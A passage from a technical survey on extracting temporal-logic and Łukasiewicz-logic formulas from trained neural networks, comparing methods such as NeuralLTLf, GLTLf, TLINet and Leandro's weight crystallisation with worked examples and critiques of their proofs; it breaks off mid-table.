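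Some formulas stayed long even after simplification. For the target "a, or always not c", one network learned a complicated set of nested conditions that classified the data perfectly. Walke and colleagues trained networks with 1, 4 and 11 filters on each dataset, discarded formulas longer than 25, and kept the shortest of the most accurate ones.

The tests of NeuralLTLf used random formulas of length 2 to 15, with 1,000 labelled sequences for each and a five-minute time limit. A rival method, which uses a logical solver to find the smallest formula that fits every example, timed out on most targets longer than 3. When 1% of the labels were wrong, it timed out on all of them. NeuralLTLf remained highly accurate in both settings.

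However, high accuracy was not always hard to achieve. A version of the solver method that tolerates errors was only slightly less accurate than NeuralLTLf, although it never found a formula longer than 3 in the time allowed. For one target of length 8, it returned the formula "b", which classified 91% of the sequences correctly, while NeuralLTLf recovered the target exactly.

On average, the extracted formulas were 1% less accurate than the trained networks. Walke and colleagues prove that the translation from a rounded filter to a formula is correct, but their proof does not cover the rounding. Their formula therefore matches the rounded network exactly, as "once 1" did for the rounded toy network, but only approximates the trained network.

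### Finding the nearest formula

Luo, Liang and colleagues, in *Bridging LTLf Inference to GNN Inference for Learning LTLf Formulae*, left the weights continuous and searched for a formula that resembles them. Their method, GLTLf, uses a graph neural network, which passes information between connected points. The points are the steps of a sequence, and each step receives information from the next. Every step uses the same weights, so the network works much like a recurrent network that reads the sequence backwards.

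Each number in the network's state represents a subformula. Suitable weights make it compute the right operator, provided that the network clips every result to the range from 0 to 1:

| Formula | Sum before clipping |
|---|---|
| not p | $1 - p_t$ |
| p and q | $p_t + q_t - 1$ |
| next p | $p_{t+1}$ |
| p until q | $p_t + 2q_t + y_{t+1} - 1$ |

Luo and colleagues prove that a network with exactly these weights computes the corresponding formula. But training only penalises weights outside the ranges in the table and favours small ones, so values such as 0.7 and 1.8 can remain. A program then compares the weights with those of each operator and scores the match as $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the distance between them.

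An example that Luo and colleagues use to explain the scoring also shows how the formula can differ from the network. Let n stand for "not q" and m for "next, not q". The final sum is

$$p_t + 0.7\,n_t + 1.8\,m_t + y_{t+1} - 1.$$

The weights for "p until m" should be 1, 2 and 1, with a constant of −1. The distance is 0.2, so this formula scores 0.83, but the comparison leaves out the weight of 0.7 on n. The formula "p and n" scores 0.77, and its comparison leaves out the weight of 1.8 on m.

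Neither formula matches the network. In a one-step sequence where p is true and q is false, there is no next step, so m and $y_{t+1}$ are 0 and the network outputs about 0.7. That is closer to true than to false, but "p until m" is false. In a two-step sequence where only q is true at the first step and neither p nor q is true at the second, the network outputs about 0.8 at the first step, but "p and n" is false there.

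GLTLf uses these scores only to shortlist up to 100 formulas, then picks the one that classifies the training sequences best. This reduces the loss of accuracy but does not eliminate it, and Luo and colleagues report a "significant gap" between the accuracy of their networks and that of their formulas. On data without errors, the formulas were 93.5% accurate for targets with three operators and about 78% accurate for targets with nine or more. A solver-based search was much more accurate when it finished, but for the largest targets it finished only 8 times out of 50, while GLTLf always returned a formula.

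### Restricting the weights to valid formulas

*End-to-End Learning of LTLf Formulae by Faithful LTLf Encoding* (Wan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this gap with a method called TLTLf, which limits the network's parameters to a "faithful encoding", a set of settings that correspond one-to-one with formulas. According to Neider and Roy, these constraints on the weights ensure that a formula consistent with the network can always be extracted.

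In the GLTLf example, a one-to-one encoding would rule out the mixed weights. The final sum would have to represent a single formula, such as "p until m" or "p and n", which a person could read without searching for the closest match. The encoding guarantees only the translation from parameters to formula, so training can still end at a formula that classifies the data badly.

Wan and colleagues report that their method improves accuracy by up to 7% over earlier methods. Restricting the weights can make a network less accurate, as it did for FERNN on the ECG data. But GLTLf's unrestricted networks lost accuracy when converted into formulas, and a faithful encoding avoids that loss.

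### Gates and time bounds

NeuralLTLf, GLTLf and TLTLf work with true and false values, while *TLINet* describes a network for real-valued signals. Each layer of this network computes the robustness of a subformula at every step of the signal. No hidden state passes from one step to the next, so the network is not strictly recurrent. Like FERNN, it uses minimum and maximum as its operators, so the same problem of choosing between them arises in both networks.

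TLINet makes this choice with a switch $\kappa$, which is 1 or −1:

$$r = \kappa \max(\kappa r_1,\; \kappa r_2,\; \dots,\; \kappa r_n).$$

Setting $\kappa = 1$ gives the maximum of the values, and $\kappa = -1$ gives the minimum. For example, with $\kappa = -1$ the values 3 and −1 give $-\max(-3, 1) = -1$. When the values come from different time steps, the maximum corresponds to "eventually" and the minimum to "always". When they come from different subformulas, the maximum corresponds to "or" and the minimum to "and".

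Further gates, each 0 or 1, determine which subformulas to include. TLINet's gates can keep several subformulas and join them, whereas a FERNN choice block passes on exactly one candidate. Each switch and gate has a real number $p$ between 0 and 1, and the gate is active if $p$ is at least 0.5. They can be trained with the straight-through estimator, as in FERNN. A penalty on the number of active gates favours short formulas.

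TLINet also learns when an operator applies. It needs only a start time $t_1$ and an end time $t_2$, however long the signal is, while FERNN's learned intervals need one weight for each step. Steps between $t_1$ and $t_2$ have a weight of 1. The weight rises gradually from 0 to 1 just before $t_1$ and falls the same way after $t_2$, which gives training a gradient.

A larger ramp width $\eta$ makes training easier, but the formula then matches the network less closely. Suppose $t_1$ is 4.3. With $\eta = 1$, step 4 lies on the ramp and has a weight of 0.7, although an interval that begins at 4.3 excludes it. With $\eta = 0.1$, step 4 correctly has a weight of 0, but no step lies on the ramp, so the gradient for $t_1$ is zero.

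### Keeping the sign right

To give every input of a maximum a gradient, one of the earlier temporal-logic networks replaced it with softmax, a weighted average in which larger values have larger weights. The TLINet paper shows how this can change a verdict. Take the signal 2, 1.1, 0.9, 0, −1 and the formula "eventually, between steps 1 and 4, the signal is above 1". Counting starts at step 0, so the formula leaves out the value 2:

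| Step | Margin | Weight in ordinary softmax | Weight in sparse softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.440 | 0.881 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.360 | 0.119 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.146 | below 0.001 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.054 | below 0.001 |
| **Result** | **0.1** (maximum) | **−0.246** | **0.076** |

The formula is true because the signal reaches 1.1 at step 1. But the large negative margins pull the ordinary softmax below zero, so a network using it would misclassify the signal.

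TLINet instead uses sparse softmax, which divides the margins by the size of the largest one and multiplies them by a constant $h$ before computing the weights. With $h = 1$, the margins in the example become 1, −1, −10 and −20. Each weight is proportional to $e^{\beta x}$, where $x$ is the rescaled margin and $\beta$ is another constant, so steps 3 and 4 have almost no influence.

The sign is always right for $n$ values if

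$$h e^{\beta h} > \frac{n-1}{e\beta}.$$

If the largest margin $h$ is positive, it contributes $h e^{\beta h}$ to the weighted sum. Each other margin $x$ contributes $x e^{\beta x}$, which is at least $-1/(e\beta)$. The condition therefore keeps the negative contributions from outweighing the positive one. If no margin is positive, the weighted average cannot be positive either.

With $h = \beta = 1$, the condition holds for up to eight values. For 60 values and $\beta = 1$, $h$ must be about 2.3. The proof assumes that every step has a weight of exactly 0 or 1, so it does not cover a step on the ramp. It also guarantees only the sign of the robustness. For example, the result was 0.076 when the true robustness was 0.1.

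For "and" and "or", TLINet uses a different approximation, which treats $p$ as the probability that a gate is on and computes the expected maximum. Suppose one subformula has a robustness of 3 and a gate with $p = 0.4$, and another has a robustness of −1 and a gate that is certainly on. The expected maximum is

$$0.4 \times 3 + 0.6 \times (-1) = 0.6.$$

Rounding turns the first gate off, which leaves −1 and reverses the verdict. A penalty of $p(1-p)$ for each gate pushes $p$ towards 0 or 1, and once every gate is at 0 or 1, the expected maximum equals the true maximum. With this approximation, the formula matches the network only if the gates have reached those values by the end of training, a condition that FERNN's rounding does not need.

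### Weights that stay continuous

Weighted signal temporal logic uses continuous weights to express how much each part of a formula matters, and does not push them to 0 or 1. Several networks learn these weights from data. *TLINet* criticises such networks for using smooth approximations that can give the wrong sign.

Continuous weights are also hard to interpret, even with an exact minimum. Suppose "and" joins two statements with margins of 2 and −3 and weights of 1 and 0.01. The weighted minimum is $\min(2, -0.03) = -0.03$, so the second statement still makes the whole formula false. Dropping that statement because of its tiny weight would make the formula true. The sign of a weighted average would depend on the sizes of the margins, which is the same fault as in a choice block that mixes its candidates. A gate of exactly 0 avoids both problems because the subformula then has no influence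 on the network and does not appear in the formula.

### How well TLINet learns

In its three case studies, TLINet learned formulas that made no errors on the original data:

| Task | A formula that it learned | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ships that sail to a port normally from those that do not | eventually, between steps 55 and 60, x is below 25.89; and always, between steps 0 and 16, y is above 23.77 | 27 seconds |
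| Recognise a robot that reaches a target and avoids an obstacle | eventually, between steps 46 and 49, it is in the target area; and always, between steps 1 and 49, it is outside the obstacle | 122 seconds |
| Separate waves with a period of 20 steps from waves with a period of 40 | at every step from 0 to 31, y falls below −0.08 at some point between 8 and 20 steps later | 236 seconds |

Each dataset had 1,000 examples of each class. On the ship data, three earlier methods for learning formulas had error rates of 1% to 9% and took 140 to 1,996 seconds. An LSTM made no errors after 19 seconds of training but produced no formula.

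The wave formula nests one temporal operator inside another. A wave with a period of 20 stays above zero for about 10 steps at a time, so it drops below zero within any 13-step window. A wave with a period of 40 can stay above zero for about 20 steps, long enough to fill the window. Five training runs on different parts of the data all produced a formula of this kind. When the researchers added noise to the signals, the average error rate was 0.9%.

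Networks that classify perfectly can still learn different formulas. Three TLINets of different sizes classified the ships without error, but their thresholds for x were 25.89, 31.00 and 37.05, each over a different time interval. These thresholds lie in gaps between the two groups of ships, so the data don't determine which is right.

*From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* applies a learner with TLINet's gates and time bounds to a harder task. The signals describe a mobile network, and the labels indicate whether its users had a good connection. One dataset comes from a simulated gaming session, with labels from a known formula that requires latency to stay below 100 milliseconds throughout and the backlog of unsent data to stay below 30 kilobytes for the last five steps.

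The network had more than enough parts to represent this formula, but the single training run in the published example returned a different one, with an accuracy of 65%. Similarly, FERNN did not find a suitable formula on the Lyft data, although one was available. Other runs of the temporal-logic network on the same 5,000 examples gave formulas with accuracies from 47% to 97%, so one run is weak evidence of how well such a method works.

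To address this, the researchers train up to ten times and keep a set of formulas that are short and differ from one another. They choose the cut-offs for length and difference with a statistical test on 120 other pairs of training and validation sets. If any cut-offs pass the test, the researchers can be 95% confident that the chance of the set containing no formula with at least 80% accuracy is below a limit the user sets. They then select the formula in the set whose lowest agreement with any other is highest.

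In the example, the method kept two formulas, with accuracies of 96.9% and 85%. The better one had the right structure, but its limits of 137 milliseconds and 55 kilobytes were wrong. On measurements from a real phone on an indoor 5G network, the selected formulas were about 87% accurate, compared with 66% for single runs. This guarantee covers accuracy on data from similar tasks, so it differs from soundness, which is agreement between a formula and its network.

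### Alternating automata

*Logic-Gated Time-Shared Feedforward Networks for Alternating Finite Automata* (Dhayalkar, 2026) describes a network that learns an automaton instead of a formula, but also has to choose between "and" and "or". A transition in an alternating automaton can lead to several states at once. An "existential" state accepts the rest of a string if at least one successor does, and a "universal" state only if all successors do. This lets an alternating automaton represent a temporal-logic formula with roughly one state for each part of the formula, while an equivalent DFA may need exponentially more.

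Dhayalkar's network has one unit for each state. When it reads the symbol $x$, it updates the vector of active states by

$$v_t = \text{step}(T_x v_{t-1} - \beta_x).$$

The matrix $T_x$ contains a 1 for each transition and 0 elsewhere, so each unit counts how many active states lead to it. The threshold $\beta$ determines the operator. For a unit with three incoming transitions, a threshold of 0.5 means "or", 2.5 means "and", and 1.5 means "at least two of the three", which is neither. During training, the thresholds can take any value, and the network uses a sigmoid that becomes steeper, like NeuralLTLf's.

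Dhayalkar presents a proof that the network simulates any alternating automaton exactly, but the proof uses a different rule from the paper's definition of acceptance. The definition combines the states that a transition leads to, while the network combines the states that lead into each unit. Suppose a universal start state has two successors on the symbol a, and only one of them is an accepting state. By the definition, the automaton rejects the string "a" because not all successors accept. The network activates both successors and accepts the string because one of them is an accepting state.

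Reading the string backwards would fix this. The network would start by marking the accepting states. At each symbol, every unit would combine the values of its successors, using a threshold based on how many it has. The start state's final value would be the automaton's answer. NeuralLTLf reads its sequences from the end for a similar reason.

Networks that Dhayalkar built directly from random automata agreed with the automata on every test string, so the program that labelled the strings probably used the network's rule too. The definition would often give different answers. Networks trained from random weights reached 100% accuracy for automata with 20 states and about 99.9% for larger ones.

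These scores do not show that training recovered the automata. A universal unit with no incoming transitions for a symbol has a threshold of −0.5, so it becomes active whenever the network reads that symbol. Half of the states were accepting, so in a large random automaton with few transitions, at least one such unit would probably be an accepting state. Almost every string would then have the label "accept", and a network that accepted everything would also score close to 100%. Dhayalkar tested extracting automata only on networks built from an automaton, whose weights and thresholds already had the right discrete values.

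## Can integer weights turn a network's arithmetic into logic?

A neuron can compute a connective of Łukasiewicz logic exactly if its weights are −1, 0 or 1, it clips its output to the range from 0 to 1, and its bias (the constant in its sum) has one of two specific values. Truth values in this logic can be any number from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and the neuron's result is exact for fractional inputs too.

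### Connectives as clipped sums

| Connective | Value | With x = 0.7 and y = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| ¬x ("not x") | $1 - x$ | 0.3 |
| x ⊗ y ("x and y") | $\max(0,\, x + y - 1)$ | 0.3 |
| x ⊕ y ("x or y") | $\min(1,\, x + y)$ | 1 |
| x ⇒ y ("if x, then y") | $\min(1,\, 1 - x + y)$ | 0.9 |

When x and y are 0 or 1, the connectives give the same results as ordinary logic. For values in between, some rules of ordinary logic can fail. If x is 0.5, then x ⊗ x is 0, so "x and x" is not equivalent to x. The minimum, which FERNN uses for "and", would give 0.5. Łukasiewicz logic can also express minima and maxima, but only by combining several connectives. For example, the maximum of x and y is ¬(¬x ⊕ y) ⊕ y.

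Each connective adds or subtracts its inputs, adds a whole number and clips the result. A formula therefore always computes a continuous function made of linear pieces with integer coefficients. Robert McNaughton proved in 1951 that the converse also holds. A function $f$ from $[0,1]^n$ to $[0,1]$ has a formula in Łukasiewicz logic if and only if it is continuous and every point lies on one of finitely many pieces of the form

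$$m_1 x_1 + \dots + m_n x_n + b, \qquad \text{with all } m_i \text{ and } b \text{ integers.}$$

Zhang and Bölcskei (2024), in *Cellular automata, many-valued logic, and deep neural networks*, give an example of a one-input function that rises as $3x$ to 1 at $x = 1/3$, stays there until $x = 2/3$, and falls as $3 - 3x$. All its coefficients are integers, and (x ⊕ x ⊕ x) ⊗ ¬(x ⊗ x ⊗ x) is a formula for it. (The formula they print lacks a "not" and gives 0 at $x = 1/3$.) They then lower the value at $x = 1/3$ from 1 to 1/3. The line from there to the next point is $2x - 1/3$, which has a fractional constant, so the new function has no formula.

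A formula can still match the new function at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 by changing slope at a different point. It can equal $x$ up to $x = 1/2$ and $3x - 1$ from there to $x = 2/3$. But no formula can give 1/2 when every input is 0 or 1, because the connectives turn whole numbers into whole numbers.

### Two biases that give a connective

Write $\text{clip}(z) = \min(1, \max(0, z))$. Suppose a neuron has $p$ weights of 1 and $n$ weights of −1. Leandro (2016), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction using Łukasiewicz Logics*, a paper first published in 2009, gives a rule for reading it, which builds on an observation by Castro and Trillas:

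- With a bias of $1 - p$, the neuron computes "and".
- With a bias of $n$, it computes "or".

In both cases, an input with a weight of −1 appears in the formula with "not" in front of it. Take weights of 1 for x, −1 for y and 1 for z, so that $p = 2$ and $n = 1$. With a bias of −1, the neuron computes x ⊗ ¬y ⊗ z. If x is 0.9, y is 0.2 and z is 0.8, its output is

$$\text{clip}(0.9 - 0.2 + 0.8 - 1) = 0.5.$$

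The connectives give the same result: 0.9 ⊗ 0.8 is 0.7, and 0.7 ⊗ 0.8 is 0.5.

With a bias of 1, the same weights compute x ⊕ ¬y ⊕ z. If x is 0.1, y is 0.9 and z is 0.3, the output is

$$\text{clip}(0.1 - 0.9 + 0.3 + 1) = 0.5,$$

which is also the sum of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3.

The rule works because $-y$ equals $(1 - y) - 1$, the truth value of "not y" minus 1. For inputs of 0 and 1, the neuron outputs 1 if at least $n + 1 - b$ of its conditions hold, where $b$ is the bias. A bias between $1 - p$ and $n$ gives a counting rule such as "at least two of three", like an in-between threshold in Dhayalkar's network.

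With weights of 1, −1 and 1, this happens at a bias of 0. Leandro calls such a neuron "un-representable" and replaces it with the most similar formula from a set of candidates. One candidate for this neuron is "z, or both x and not y", which gives the wrong output for one of the eight combinations of 0s and 1s.

But the neuron's coefficients are integers, so McNaughton's theorem guarantees that it has an exact formula. Zhang and Bölcskei (2024), in *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks*, use a rule that finds one by removing inputs step by step. If $f$ is the neuron's sum and $f_\circ$ is the same sum with one x taken away, then

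$$\text{clip}(f) = \big(\text{clip}(f_\circ) \oplus x\big) \otimes \text{clip}(f_\circ + 1).$$

For $f = x - y + z$, the remaining sum is $z - y$. Its clipped value is z ⊗ ¬y, and with 1 added it is z ⊕ ¬y. The exact formula is therefore

$$\big((z \otimes \neg y) \oplus x\big) \otimes (z \oplus \neg y).$$

The formula agrees with the neuron on fractions as well as on 0s and 1s, but it is longer because y and z each appear twice. If the absolute values of the weights add up to $m$, the method may produce a formula with up to $2^m - 1$ occurrences of variables.

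### A row from the Deductron

Neurons with in-between biases also occur in practice. *Deductron* (Rychlik, 2018) describes a small recurrent network that decodes a toy script of Xs and Os. The network receives only the upper halves of the letters, which look like V and Λ and can join into a zigzag. The middle of a zigzag looks the same for a row of Xs as for a row of Os, so the network has to store how the zigzag began.

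At each step, the network reads two neighbouring columns of three pixels, $x_0$ to $x_2$ and $x_3$ to $x_5$. One layer of neurons tests these pixels and controls the memory cells. Each cell holds a value $z$ that depends on two of the neurons, $u$ and $v$:

$$z_t = u_t + (1 - u_t)(1 - v_t)\, z_{t-1}.$$

If every value is 0 or 1, the cell becomes 1 when $u$ is 1, becomes 0 when $v$ is 1 and $u$ is 0, and otherwise keeps its value. The cell therefore computes "not $v$ since $u$", using the usual "since" operator of temporal logic.

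Rychlik's neurons fire when their sum is 0 or less. A row of weights is therefore a single "and" if its bias equals the number of −1s in the row. One search produced a row with the sum

$$x_1 - x_2 + x_3 + x_4 - x_5 + 1.$$

The row has two weights of −1, so "and" would need a bias of 2. The neuron would then fire only if $x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ were 0 and $x_2$ and $x_5$ were 1. With a bias of 1, it also fires if exactly one of these five conditions fails.

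Rychlik leaves it to the reader to check that no single "and" matches this neuron, but counting proves it. The five inputs have 32 combinations. An "and" of any number of these inputs, each with or without "not", is true for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 combinations. The neuron fires for six: the one that meets all five conditions and the five that fail exactly one. Its formula is "at least four of the five conditions hold", which becomes five alternatives when written with "and" and "or".

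The formula is shorter if it only has to be right on valid images. In the toy script, each column has at most one black pixel, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ are never both 1, and at most one of $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ is 1. On these images, the neuron computes "$x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ are 0, and $x_2$ or $x_5$ is 1".

Rychlik found the weights by simulated annealing, a random search that changes one value at a time and accepts worse results less and less often. The search needs no gradients, so it can work directly with discrete weights. A version with four memory cells has about $3 \times 10^{34}$ possible settings, and Rychlik's searches finished in minutes. Repeated searches found only two perfect solutions. Training used a single image of the string XOOXXO, but the resulting network also decoded an image of about 500 columns with stretched letters.

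Rychlik also tried setting every bias to the number of −1s in its row. This would make every neuron an "and", the easiest kind to read, but the search for good networks was then much less successful.

The logical reading is exact only if the neurons output exactly 0 or 1. During the search they used a steep sigmoid, and even at the end a neuron that should be off could output 0.007. If both controlling neurons output 0.007 at every step, a stored 1 would drift towards 0.5 over a few hundred steps. Replacing the sigmoid with a step function prevents this drift.

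### Driving the weights to integers

Gradient-based training seldom produces integer weights by itself. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) compares three ways of driving weights to integers, a process Leandro calls crystallisation.

The Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm (LM) uses an estimate of the error's curvature to take larger steps in better directions than gradient descent. Leandro's original version could take steps of size 47 when the weights were around 0.1, and the new paper corrects this. LM may still converge to weights that are not close to integers. In the comparison, Leandro combined LM with shortcut connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

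Another strategy is the straight-through estimator. In the forward pass, weights above 1/3 count as 1, weights below −1/3 count as −1, and the rest count as 0.

The third strategy, proximal regularisation, first trains the network without restrictions. It then adds two penalties, one on the size of the weights and one of the form $w^2(1 - w^2)$, which is 0 at −1, 0 and 1. The second penalty has a minimum only at 0, although Leandro describes it as a well around each of the three values. At 1 it is still falling, so it pushes weights past 1, and the method has to cut them back at the end.

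Near the end of training, Leandro also applies a function that moves weights gradually towards integers. For a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 it is

$$\Upsilon_n(w) = \cos^n\!\big((1 - w)\,\tfrac{\pi}{2}\big),$$

with $n$ rising from 2 to 4, 8 and 16. At $n = 2$ it moves 0.7 up to 0.79 and 0.3 down to 0.21, as intended. Leandro states that it approaches ordinary rounding as $n$ grows, but in fact it pulls every weight below 1 towards 0. One application at each setting takes 0.7 to 0.79, 0.81, 0.69 and finally 0.14, which rounds to 0 instead of 1. To end up at 1, a weight must already be above about 0.95 when $n$ reaches 16.

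### Crystallised but inaccurate

Leandro tested the strategies on six standard datasets, with ten training runs for each combination. The table shows average test accuracy, and its last column shows how many LM runs crystallised. Every run of the other two strategies crystallised.

| Dataset | LM with shortcuts | Straight-through | Proximal | LM runs crystallised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom (edible or not) | 66.8% | 66.5% | 66.0% | 6 of 10 |
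| Heart disease | 57.0% | 60.7% | 60.0% | 9 of 10 |
| MONK-1 | 56.5% | 60.0% | 55.8% | 7 of 10 |
| MONK-2 | 63.1% | 70.4% | 67.1% | 7 of 10 |
| MONK-3 | 71.4% | 63.2% | 47.2% | 10 of 10 |
| Breast cancer | 63.2% (before rounding) | 57.2% | 63.2% | 0 of 10 |

A program can round the weights of any network, so a crystallisation rate of 100% is useful only if the rounded network classifies well. On every dataset except MONK-1, the proximal networks gave the same answer for every example in all ten runs. Their scores on those datasets are therefore the scores of a constant answer, though on MONK-3 always giving the other label would score 52.8%. The best strategy beat a constant answer by about 19 percentage points on MONK-3 and 10 on MONK-1, but by less than 4 on the other datasets.

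Leandro's original method had done much better on the mushroom data. After earlier rounds of training narrowed the inputs from 111 to seven, it found a formula with two alternatives of three conditions each. This formula misclassified 48 of 8,124 mushrooms.

A network can crystallise without finding the right formula, as a test with known answers also shows. Leandro generated data from two short formulas and, for each formula, trained ten networks with each strategy. LM recovered one formula exactly in five runs and the other in one. On the formula LM recovered five times, the proximal networks crystallised in all ten runs but always output 0.

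### The MONK-3 formula

The most successful run was on MONK-3, where one LM network reached 97.2% and gave the formula

$$\neg(\text{body\_shape} \oplus \text{jacket\_colour}).$$

The MONK datasets describe imaginary robots. The network has 17 inputs of 0 or 1, one for each possible value of each attribute, such as "the jacket is blue". The printed formula cannot be evaluated, because "body shape" is not a truth value. The rule behind MONK-3 accepts robots whose jacket is not blue and whose body is not octagonal, as well as robots with a green jacket and a sword. If the formula means "not (octagonal body or blue jacket)", it classifies 420 of the 432 test robots correctly, or 97.2%.

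Leandro attributes the remaining 2.8% to label noise, but the benchmark adds noise only to the training data. The network learned only one half of the rule, and its 12 errors are the robots with an octagonal body, a green jacket and a sword.

Leandro's account of how the network computes the formula also conflicts with the paper's definition of the network. By that definition, a "merge neuron" adds a layer's output $F_j$ to the unchanged input $h_j$:

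$$\text{clip}(F_j + h_j + b_j).$$

Leandro proves that this neuron computes "and" if $b_j$ is −1 and "or" if it is 0, whatever the weights inside the layer. The proof needs $F_j$ to lie between 0 and 1, which a linear layer does not guarantee. If $F_j$ is 2, $h_j$ is 0 and $b_j$ is −1, the neuron outputs 1, but "and" should give 0 because $h_j$ is false.

In the account of the MONK-3 network, the shortcut has its own weights rather than carrying its input unchanged. These weights crystallised to the same combination as the main path, $y$ = "octagonal body or blue jacket". The merge neuron then has a bias of −1 and computes y ⊗ y, which is $\max(0, 2y - 1)$. This equals $y$ only when $y$ is 0 or 1. If $y$ could be 0.6, the network would output 0.8 and the printed formula would give 0.4. The MONK inputs are all 0 or 1, so the network and the formula agree on this dataset. But because its shortcut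 is learned, this network is not the one that Leandro defines and proves the theorem about.

The 97.2% comes from a single run, and the ten runs averaged 71.4%. All ten crystallised, so most must have ended at worse networks.

### Reading a formula with fractions

A formula for heart disease shows what changes when the inputs are not just 0 and 1. Leandro scaled measurements such as blood pressure to the range from 0 to 1. One proximal network used only five of the 22 inputs, and its formula was

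$$\text{disease} = \neg a \otimes \neg b.$$

Here $a$ stands for "low blood pressure, no abnormal reading under exercise and no narrowed vessels", and $b$ for "high maximum heart rate, no narrowed vessels and a chest pain type other than asymptomatic". The formula was right for 85% of the test patients. This network cannot be one of the ten in the table, because those all scored 60.0%.

The formula matches the network exactly, but a reader who takes "and" and "not" in their everyday sense will sometimes predict the wrong answer. Leandro writes that any clinician can verify the formula, and reads it as predicting disease when neither set of healthy signs is present. The output is $\text{clip}(1 - a - b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the truth values of the two sets of signs, and the cut-off for disease is 0.5. If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.3, neither set is close to true, yet the output is 0.4 and the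 patient counts as healthy.

All of Leandro's networks are feed-forward. They receive all their inputs at once and pass no hidden state from one step to the next, so the experiments do not show whether crystallisation works for sequences.

### Copying a recurrent layer for each step

In *Towards Logical Representations of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Preto extends the link with Łukasiewicz logic to recurrent networks that have rational weights (fractions of whole numbers) and clip every output to the range from 0 to 1. The toy network $h_t = \min(1,\; 0.7x_t + 0.8h_{t-1})$ is one example.

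Plain Łukasiewicz logic cannot halve a number, so Preto adds helper variables and conditions that fix their values. To represent half of $x$, for example, the construction uses a variable $Z$ and requires that Z ⊕ Z equals $x$ and that $Z$ is at most 1/2. The second condition matters when $x$ is 1, because any $Z$ from 1/2 upwards would satisfy the first. The number 1/2 comes from another variable, which must equal its own negation.

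Preto's example has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two hidden numbers, $g$ and $h$, which start at 0:

$$g_t = \text{clip}(g_{t-1} - x_{2,t}), \qquad h_t = \text{clip}(h_{t-1} + \tfrac12 x_{1,t}), \qquad y_t = \text{clip}(g_t + h_t).$$

To represent two steps, Preto writes out the formulas for the hidden layer twice, with new variables for each copy. Further conditions set the initial hidden values to 0, make the hidden inputs of the second copy equal the results of the first, and pass the results of the second copy to the output formula. This takes twelve conditions in all, and the output formula itself is just g ⊕ h. With inputs of (0.6, 0.3) and then (0.8, 0.5), the network computes:

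| Step | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $g$ | $h$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | clip(0 − 0.3) = 0 | clip(0 + 0.3) = 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | clip(0 − 0.5) = 0 | clip(0.3 + 0.4) = 0.7 | 0.7 |

The number $g$ starts at 0 and can only fall, so it stays at 0 and $x_2$ has no effect. After two steps, the output is the average of the two values of $x_1$. The twelve conditions imply this, but it is not easy to see from them.

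They also cover only sequences of length two. Each further step needs another copy of the layer, and for this network a sequence of length $k$ needs $5k + 2$ conditions, or 502 for a hundred steps. No single formula of this kind covers every length, even though the output at any length is just half the sum of $x_1$ so far, capped at 1. A FERNN formula, by contrast, applies to sequences of any length because it contains operators such as "once" and "historically".

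Preto's construction starts from given weights, so it offers no evidence on whether training can find weights that lead to a readable formula. It is intended mainly for verification. Preto and Finger, in *Neural Networks into Łukasiewicz Logic, with Applications to Formal Verification*, show how a solver can check whether any input makes a feed-forward network's output reach a given value, or whether small changes to the input can reverse a confident "yes". The solver does not need the formulas to be readable. Preto and Finger call the results for recurrent networks preliminary.

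### From integer to real weights

For feed-forward networks, exact extraction does not depend on integer weights. The algorithm by Zhang and Bölcskei applies to ReLU networks, whose neurons have no upper limit on their outputs. If the weights are integers and the network maps inputs between 0 and 1 to an output in the same range, it works as follows:

1. Replace each ReLU neuron with clipped ones. A neuron whose sum never exceeds 2, for example, equals $\text{clip}(t) + \text{clip}(t - 1)$, where $t$ is the sum.
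2. Find a formula for each clipped neuron by removing one input at a time, as in the earlier example.
3. Substitute the formulas for one layer into those for the next.

The extracted formula is exact but not unique. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) uses this non-uniqueness to study different networks that compute the same function. The axioms of Łukasiewicz logic are enough to turn the formula for one such network into the formula for any other.

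Networks with different structures can compute the same function but give formulas of very different lengths. Zhang and Bölcskei compare networks for a zigzag function with $2^s$ straight pieces. A deep network that applies the same small step $s$ times gives a formula with $4^s$ occurrences of the variable. For a network with a single hidden layer, the formula's length grows roughly like $2^{2^{s+1}}$. At $s = 4$, the first expression equals 256 and the second is in the billions.

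Rational weights require an extra operator that divides a truth value by a whole number. If $s$ is a common denominator of the weights and bias, the algorithm replaces a neuron with $s$ neurons that have integer weights, and divides each result by $s$:

$$\text{clip}(z) = \frac{1}{s}\Big(\text{clip}(sz) + \text{clip}(sz - 1) + \dots + \text{clip}(sz - s + 1)\Big).$$

For the toy network's update, $z$ is $0.7x + 0.8h$ and $s$ is 10. Each of the ten new neurons has weights of 7 and 8, which add up to 15, so its formula can contain up to $2^{15} - 1 = 32{,}767$ variable occurrences before simplification. Preto's helper variables avoid the division operator, so existing solvers for plain Łukasiewicz logic can handle the result, but they add conditions that a reader has to track.

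For real weights, the logic gains an operator that multiplies a truth value by any constant from 0 to 1. *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (2026) also characterises neural networks by extensions of Łukasiewicz logic. With this operator, the algorithm can remove an input together with its whole weight, and the toy network's update becomes

$$0.7x \oplus 0.8h.$$

This formula is short and exact, but it is only the neuron's arithmetic in different notation. It still contains the weights 0.7 and 0.8, and working out that a single 1 keeps the network accepting for two steps takes the same calculation as before.

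## Does an exact formula explain the data, and is a network needed to find it?

An exact formula describes what its classifier does with every signal, but it may not explain why the data are labelled as they are, because very different formulas can fit the same data. A network is only one way to find such a formula. Programs that search directly through formulas solve most benchmark tasks within a minute, although those tasks have true-or-false signals and error-free labels.

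### Two formulas for the same data

Suppose a railway has recorded a train's speed on four short runs, two normal and two with faulty brakes. An engineer considers two formulas and evaluates each at the last step:

| Run | Speeds | Label | "Historically, speed below 30" | "Speed below 30 now" |
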